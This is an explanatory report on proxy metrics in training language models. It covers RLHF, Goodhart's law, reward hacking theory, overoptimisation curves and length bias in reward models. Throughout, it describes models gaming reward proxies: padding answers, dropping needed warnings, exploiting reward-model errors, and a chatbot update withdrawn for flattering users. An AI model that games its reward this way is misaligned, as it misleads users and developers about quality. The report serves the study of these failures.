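# Proxy metrics such as length and user ratings in optimising generated text

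## How generated text is measured and optimised

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting one word fragment at a time. Developers tune them partly by using things a computer can count, such as the length of an answer or the number of users who give it a thumbs-up. These counts are usually related to good writing, but they can rise while the writing gets worse.

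Optimising for user ratings can remove information that some users need. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chatbots, gives two answers to a user who wants to sleep better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a set of headed lists that ends by advising that persistent or severe sleep problems may be worth taking to a clinician. Lambert uses the pair to illustrate differences of format. Suppose, though, that most users prefer the short answer because it is quicker to read, and that a developer keeps whichever style gets more thumbs-up clicks. Most of those users lose nothing, but a user whose sleeplessness comes from an untreated illness loses the advice to see a clinician. That user may well have clicked thumbs-up too, without knowing the advice was missing.

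### Proxies and targets

The thumbs-up count in this example is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one wants, which is the *target*. For informative text, the target is mainly accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

A text can easily be accurate but incomplete, or the reverse. *Factual precision* is the share of the claims in a text that are true. *Completeness*, or recall, is the share of the facts a reader needs that the text contains. If nine of an answer's ten claims are true, its factual precision is 90 per cent; if its reader needed five facts and it supplies three, its completeness is 60 per cent. The short answer about sleep makes only sound recommendations, so its only fault is incompleteness. Deleting a false sentence can raise precision, but no deletion can raise completeness. Completeness is also harder to check, because a rater has to know what the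 text should have included.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came out shortly before ChatGPT. One of their tests, TruthfulQA, scores whether an answer is true separately from whether it is informative. When they told the model to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, it tended to give true answers that told the reader little.

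Developers use several kinds of proxy. Length is counted in words or in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Readability formulas estimate how much schooling a reader needs, mostly from the length of sentences and words. Thumbs and emoji reactions record how a user felt about one reply, and a vote between two answers records which one a person preferred. Engagement measures, such as the number of messages in a conversation or the share of users who return the next day, show whether people keep using a product, but not why.

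Proxy metrics are attractive partly because they save time and money. An expert may need several minutes to check one medical answer, while a program can count its words at once and a popular chatbot can collect clicks from unpaid users. Even simple human comparisons are expensive in bulk. Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which open research groups could not afford. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same reason for using a second model instead of human raters during training.

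Optimising for proxies also works, up to a point. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because the company had trained InstructGPT on their preferences. Stronger evidence is that this training also improved accuracy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarising, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

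### Where a proxy acts on text

A metric affects generated text only when someone uses it for selection. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system is selected or trained to score well on a proxy, and a developer can apply it at four points.

The easiest way to optimise text for a proxy metric is through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. An instruction to answer in under 100 words makes length a goal without any training. A developer can also use a proxy to choose the wording of a prompt. Two members of the InstructGPT team competed to find the best text to put before users' requests, each spending an hour working with GPT-3. The winning text was the one that led GPT-3 to score highest on a *reward model*, a model trained to predict a human judgement or user reaction.

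In *best-of-n* selection, the system writes n drafts of an answer, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for that score. On average, the best of 4 random drafts outscores 80 per cent of what the model might have written, and the best of 100 outscores 99 per cent. These percentages refer only to the proxy score, and a draft that scores poorly because it lacks charm may be the only one that includes a necessary warning. Best-of-n does not change the model, but a developer can then train the model on the winning drafts, a method Lambert calls rejection sampling.

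Training on a reward model goes further, because it alters the model's internal parameters and so every answer the model gives afterwards.

Metrics are last applied when a company decides whether to release a new version. In an *A/B test*, the company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. Random assignment makes the test good evidence about whatever the company records, such as whether version B caused more thumbs-up clicks, but it provides no evidence about omissions that users don't notice. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in such tests, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users. A single test applies little optimisation pressure, but the pressure grows considerably over a year if a company tests every change and always keeps the winner.

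### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of the known failures involve training a generator to optimise a proxy metric. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a generator to score well on a reward model built from human preferences. InstructGPT's three-step version became the standard method.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts. This first step, supervised fine-tuning, turns a program that only continues text into one that answers questions.

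In the second step, the contractors judged answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists ratings, such as marks out of ten, as an alternative. But people give marks inconsistently, and choosing between two answers avoids this problem.

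Pairs have to become scores before they can serve as a reward. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If texts A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to win. If A leads by 1 point, it wins about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same number to every score does not change them.

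The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. For each pair, training minimises the loss

−log P(winner preferred to loser)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls to 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 points, and rises to 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. Over many pairs, the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever the contractors tended to choose. The calculation is the same whether they picked an answer because it was correct or because it looked thorough.

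By this stage the score already differs from the target. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. Two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices with about 70 per cent accuracy. The instructions added to the difference. The team put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but for the final evaluation it told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Lambert calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy".

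The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model receives a prompt from a new set of about 31,000, writes an answer, and gets a score from the reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. No human looks at the answers during a round, but the team can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

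A generator that chases the score without limit may drift into odd text that the reward model happens to like. To hold it back, developers subtract a penalty, so that the quantity the training maximises is

r(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

The average of that logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. The whole term is called the *KL penalty*, and the constant β sets its strength. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05. At that setting, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.23 points for an answer that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start.

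Lambert derives the ideal outcome of such training, in which the model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. β therefore directly controls optimisation pressure. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 points in reward, the higher-scoring one ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other when β is 0.05, and about 1.2 times as likely when β is 0.5.

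*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) points out that the penalty also keeps the generator's answers close to the limited sample of text the reward model learned from, where its scores are more reliable. A better reward model allows a weaker penalty, so *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lowered β to 0.0325 for its largest reward models.

However, the KL penalty does not measure qualities such as truth or completeness. If the starting model already leaves out the warning in half of its answers about sleep, the trained model can leave it out in nearly all of them while incurring only a small penalty. InstructGPT also scored lower than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, despite the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this decline by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

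### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The concern that a measure becomes less reliable when used as a target predates language models and comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets.

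Goodhart presented the idea at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The bank lists his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first to refer to what became *Goodhart's law*. He wrote that a statistical regularity that people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also offers two explanations for the effect. People governed by a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target have an interest in reporting success, so they may overlook the manipulation.

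The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. Her "target" is the number people aim for, which this report calls the proxy. Strathern had examination results in mind. The more a university expects every student to get a good degree, the less the degree helps to tell one student from another.

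The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell arrived at a similar law in the 1970s by studying social programmes. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator attracts corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In a school experiment in Texarkana that he cited, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to discover this. Campbell accepted achievement tests in schools that teach for general competence, but he held that once the scores become the goal, they stop indicating what pupils know and also harm the teaching. Another of his examples, from studies of Soviet industry, resembles the use of word counts as a target.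 A nail factory with a quota by weight made the largest nails, and one with a quota by number made the smallest.

Campbell's law is stronger than Goodhart's. Goodhart and Strathern describe a measure that loses its information, while Campbell adds damage to what is being measured. With generated text, the measure can lose information without this damage. If every chatbot learns to close with the same friendly sentence and every thumbs-up rate rises, the rate becomes a worse guide to which chatbot is better, but no reader is worse off. Readers are worse off when an answer leaves out a warning they needed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) covers both optimisation that has become useless and optimisation that does harm, and separates the mechanisms that lead to them.

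## When optimising a proxy harms the target

A proxy can diverge from its target because of noise, extreme values, a mistaken idea of what causes what, or someone gaming the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call these regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Several can affect the same text at once, but they need different remedies, and noise alone does not make text worse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

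*Regressional Goodhart* arises because an imperfect measure contains noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raised it. If an editor keeps the essay with the highest mark out of 100 essays, that essay is probably good, but its marker was probably also generous. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes text outside the range where the relationship between proxy and target was observed. Suppose the answers in a set of comparisons run from 20 to 80 words, and raters usually prefer the longer one. A reward model trained on these comparisons may score a 300-word answer even higher, although no rater ever saw one that long. In this case, the learned rule is too simple. In other cases, the relationship itself changes at some point, as when an app cuts off answers at a fixed length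 and every extra word hides more of the conclusion.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between noise and extremal failures to that between estimating within the range of one's data and estimating beyond it. Someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it using Bayes' rule, but extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

*Causal Goodhart* comes from treating a correlation as a cause. Writers who check their facts also tend to add references, so answers with references are more accurate on average. A system prompt that requires references may produce them without the checking. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post by Garrabrant that the later paper expands, points out that this failure disappears when one only chooses among existing options. A developer who picks drafts that already have references may still get the more careful ones, so a proxy that fails as an instruction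 can still work in best-of-n selection.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another party with different goals. If a website pays its writers for good readability scores, a writer can put full stops in the middle of long sentences. The shorter sentences improve the score but make the text harder to follow. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses to incentives cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

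### Noise causes a shortfall

A small calculation shows what noise costs. Let a draft's proxy score P be its quality Q plus an error N:

P = Q + N

Q and N are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), so the average draft has a quality of 0. A system writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest P.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. P has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, compared with 1 for Q, so the highest P score among 100 drafts averages about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in P, so on average half of a high score is quality and half is error. The chosen draft therefore has an expected quality of about 1.8, while a developer who could see quality directly would have chosen a draft averaging 2.5.

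The noise lowers the chosen draft's expected quality by 0.7 points, and the draft's score is about twice its quality. But the chosen draft is still far better than an average one, and selecting from more drafts continues to help. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts has an expected quality of about 2.3. *Goodhart Taxonomy* concludes that when noise is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy score remains the best choice.

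*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this is just the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, and so is irrelevant to Goodhart's law, which is about things going unexpectedly wrong. That seems right if a developer only has to choose a draft, but a developer who reports the winning draft's score as the system's quality will mislead people.

### Too short and too long

For optimisation to do harm, the relationship between proxy and target has to change direction. Length is a simple example. The following formula for the quality of an answer of w words is invented, and its constants come from no experiment:

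Q(w) = 10(1 − e^(−w/50)) − 0.03w

The first term stands for useful information, which accumulates quickly, then levels off at 10 points. The second subtracts 0.03 points for every word the reader has to read. Quality peaks at 5.7 points near 95 words, compared with 3.2 at 25 words and 1.0 at 300.

Neither "shorter" nor "longer" therefore works as a goal, because each improves answers over only part of the range. If a developer's answers average 150 words and score 5.0 points, trimming them to 95 words raises the score, but trimming them to 25 leaves it lower than it was at the start. If the answers average 60 words and score 5.2 points, lengthening them to 95 raises the score, but lengthening them to 300 loses four-fifths of the original quality.

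In both cases, every small step towards the peak improves the answers, so a correlation that the developer measures at the start does not show the later decline. A fixed goal of 95 words would avoid both errors if all questions had the same curve, but a question about drug interactions probably needs more words than one about the capital of France.

### What the proxy leaves out

A metric can also do harm by leaving out some of what matters, even if it measures the rest perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine optimises a fixed proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes.

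Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have finished.

A hundred-word limit on answers creates this kind of trade-off. Suppose, again as an invented example, that an answer contains a words of advice and b words of warnings, that a + b cannot exceed 100, and that its usefulness is √a + √b, so the first few words on either subject add more than later ones. The proxy is the number of words of advice. An over-cautious draft with 20 words of advice and 80 of warnings has a usefulness of 13.4. Replacing warnings with advice raises this to 14.1 at an even split. Beyond that point the proxy keeps rising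 but usefulness falls, reaching 10 when all 100 words are advice.

Without the limit, a writer could add advice and keep the warnings. The trade-off might remain, though, because readers have limited attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use limited attention as the constraint in one of their examples, a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of these attributes as the proxy, and optimising any pair eventually made the overall result worse.

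The second theorem is that optimisation can make things worse than any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the square-root example, help to produce this. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough to do the damage. Text only partly meets the second condition. The number of words on warnings cannot go below zero, so the loss is limited to what the omitted warnings were worth. That is very little for a film review, but it may be a great deal for instructions on taking a medicine.

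Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to require the machine to leave the attributes the proxy omits unchanged, in which case any gain on a suitably built proxy is a real gain. A program that shortens text, for example, would have to keep every warning in the original. The other is for a person to revise the proxy regularly so that it includes whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes little between revisions.

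### Definitions of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising a reward through a feature the reward happens to favour, without doing the intended task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition. It uses the term *policy* for a system's complete rule for choosing what to do, such as a language model's probabilities for each next word fragment. A proxy and a target are *hackable* if some policy A scores higher than some policy B on the proxy but lower on the target.

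Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

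Even the two-room reward becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so nine days out of ten, earns an average reward of 0.9 and is worth 0.9 points a day. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns no reward but is worth 1 point a day. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the target does, or if either the proxy or the target rates all policies equally. Language models normally choose their words at random according to probabilities, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a perfectly safe reward.

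The definition is very strict, however, because one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce a policy close to either. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that for any finite list of differing policies, such as five finished models awaiting release, there is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between at least some of them without ranking them exactly as the target does.

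*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how people choose metrics in practice. The definition starts from a base policy, which for a chatbot would be the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the target in the base policy's behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the target lower than it was under the base policy.

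This definition separates reward hacking from *overoptimisation*, which is training past the point where further gains on the proxy lower the target. On the invented length curve, training that lengthens answers from 60 words to 120 goes past the peak, but at 5.5 points the answers are still better than at the start. The developer has overoptimised, but this is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

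Sometimes optimising a proxy neither helps nor harms the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and reserve the strong form for cases of harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example of the weak form from legal reasoning. Its experiment trained a model on a reward for surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training pushed the surface features as far as the token limit allowed.

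### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so the OpenAI team used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a text generator against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

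It first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also usually written β. The second formula cannot hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

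For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of drafts alone: it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results:

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, a developer who generates 60,000 drafts gets an answer hardly better than the best of 4. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

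Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted only to existing data. They attribute the decline, and so the β term, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Noise like that in the worked example would have made the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but not fall. They also mention other experiments in which optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

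Larger proxy reward models and more data both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

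They also estimated the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model at regular intervals. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further retraining brings less. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

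The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is a reward model like the proxies and may fail to detect the same flaws. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, the difference between what raters choose and what people want. If the raters whose choices trained the gold model overlooked missing warnings, the gold reward could rise while the text became less complete.

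*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not eliminate it.

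The effect of model size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimisation in generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews later results, which are mixed. In direct training on preferences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion, but in other tasks more capable systems have often exploited a flawed reward more.

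The most substantial addition concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. If K is smaller, more optimisation can still help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and the developer risks overoptimising. The allowed divergence should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

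Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain did grow roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well in several tests. Because this growth is so slow, adding data is an inefficient remedy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40 per cent. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences or by training a generator.

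### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model makes very rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential decay as x grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed, so values far from its mean are extremely rare.

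Suppose the chance of an error above x points is 1/x³, so that errors are heavy-tailed. One answer in a billion then gets more than 1,000 undeserved points. If training makes such answers appear 1 per cent of the time, the average reward rises by at least 10 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.15. Errors above a million points occur once in 10^18 answers. If training makes them appear once in 100,000 answers, the average also rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 50.

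A model could therefore get arbitrarily high reward at almost no penalty by producing a few bizarre answers and leaving the rest no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that all the benefit of optimisation disappears, not that a disaster follows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly prove that whether optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the difference between measure and goal.

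Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between the new and old probabilities, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the example with errors above a million points, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million, so even a weak penalty would prevent the change. In their experiments, which included RLHF, the chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty.

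It is uncertain whether real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 chatbot texts. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best they found would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

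This result is hard to reconcile with the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw, because Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit. They think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. But they say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

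Selecting for a high score can fail if the score's errors depend on an answer's quality, even when the score is correct on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Almost all of the highest scores then go to middling answers that were overrated by chance, and selecting more strongly does not find the excellent ones. Something similar could happen with raters who recognise brilliant and terrible answers but guess about the rest.

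### When a proxy stays useful

Many of these theorems describe what happens if optimisation never stops. Real training stops, and until the target peaks, optimising the proxy improves it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal causes catastrophe. It shows that even under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

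A proxy can also remain useful when the other assumptions fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that nobody revises the proxy and that improving what it measures eventually uses up resources needed for what it omits. Correcting spelling takes nothing away from an answer's warnings, so a spelling score can stay useful under heavy optimisation. The heavy-tail proof shows that a bad policy with a high reward exists, but training may well produce a different one. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure. Kwa and colleagues caution that a cap causes trouble when the true stakes have no limit, as in share trading, where a program would then have no reason to avoid very large losses.

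None of the theorems can be used to locate the peak for a particular chatbot. Finding it requires a second measure that is not used in the optimisation. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends one whose errors are independent of the first measure's errors. In the calculation with 100 drafts, the winning draft's first score was about 3.5, but a second rater with independent noise would give it about 1.8 on average, which is its true quality. If two raters both fail to notice that the advice to see a doctor is missing, their errors are not independent, and their agreement would make the incomplete answer look better supported than it is.

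## Reward models that favour longer answers

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores even when the extra words add nothing. *Length bias* is a rater's or model's tendency to score text by its length, independently of its content. It usually starts as a mild preference in the comparison data, and training strengthens it.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer of two answers won 56, 60 and 63 per cent of the time in three public sets of comparisons. Longer answers may have won for good reason, since they often contain more information, but a reward model can detect length much more easily than information. Reward models trained on the same three sets picked the winner 61.5, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. Always choosing the longer answer therefore achieves nearly half of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

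Suppose a reward model has learned only that the longer answer wins 56 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04, as in Singhal and colleagues' main experiments, ideal reinforcement learning would make the longer of two initially equally likely answers about 300 times as likely as the other. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a slight preference for length in the data can lead the generator to favour longer answers consistently.

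Singhal and colleagues also tracked a reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it had barely learned to tell the two answers apart. In most of the pairs it learned easily, the preferred answer was the longer one, while the pairs it confidently got wrong were overwhelmingly ones where the preferred answer was shorter. A small number of easy pairs may therefore determine much of a reward model's behaviour.

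### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then trained generators, all based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, in three settings. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that no person compared. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the one written under a prompt asking for something unhelpful counts as the loser.

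Training with PPO made answers longer in every setting. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Suppose answers of 100 tokens score 0 and answers of 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training. If training lengthens every answer from 100 to 200 tokens, the average reward rises by 1 point, but the reward within each band stays the same, so length explains the whole increase.

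| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 drafts | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2 per cent figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training. With triple the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure rose to 15 per cent. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the maximum length, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

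The win rates come from a second experiment, in which the team replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

A length-only reward scores an answer by how close it is to a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length gets a reward of 1, and one half as long gets 0.5, regardless of content. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models compared the trained generators with the untrained one. Generators trained on the length-only reward did about as well as those trained on learned reward models.

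Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters might favour length, but such a bias cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the generator trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of its comparisons, whereas choosing the longest of eight drafts produced without this training gave 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent, so training had changed more than length. The team hypothesises that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the generator had to lengthen its answers with description. Without the penalty, the win rate for the generator trained only for length fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD.

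To curb length, the team tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, leaving long answers out of training, and rescaling the reward. Answers still came out longer than before training, and in several cases the reward did not rise at all. Removing preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and simulated raters preferred them to the ordinary PPO answers 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53 per cent, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

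### Length bias in newer reward models

The bias has persisted, though not in every reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 open reward models from the public leaderboard RewardBench. The correlation between reward and length averaged 0.29 in absolute value. This average includes some models that favoured shorter answers.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between answer length and reward for a reward model from AllenAI, which rose to 0.44 after an attempt to remove the bias. The same paper describes the Skywork family of reward models as trained to have no length bias. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that generators do not exploit length with every model and dataset.

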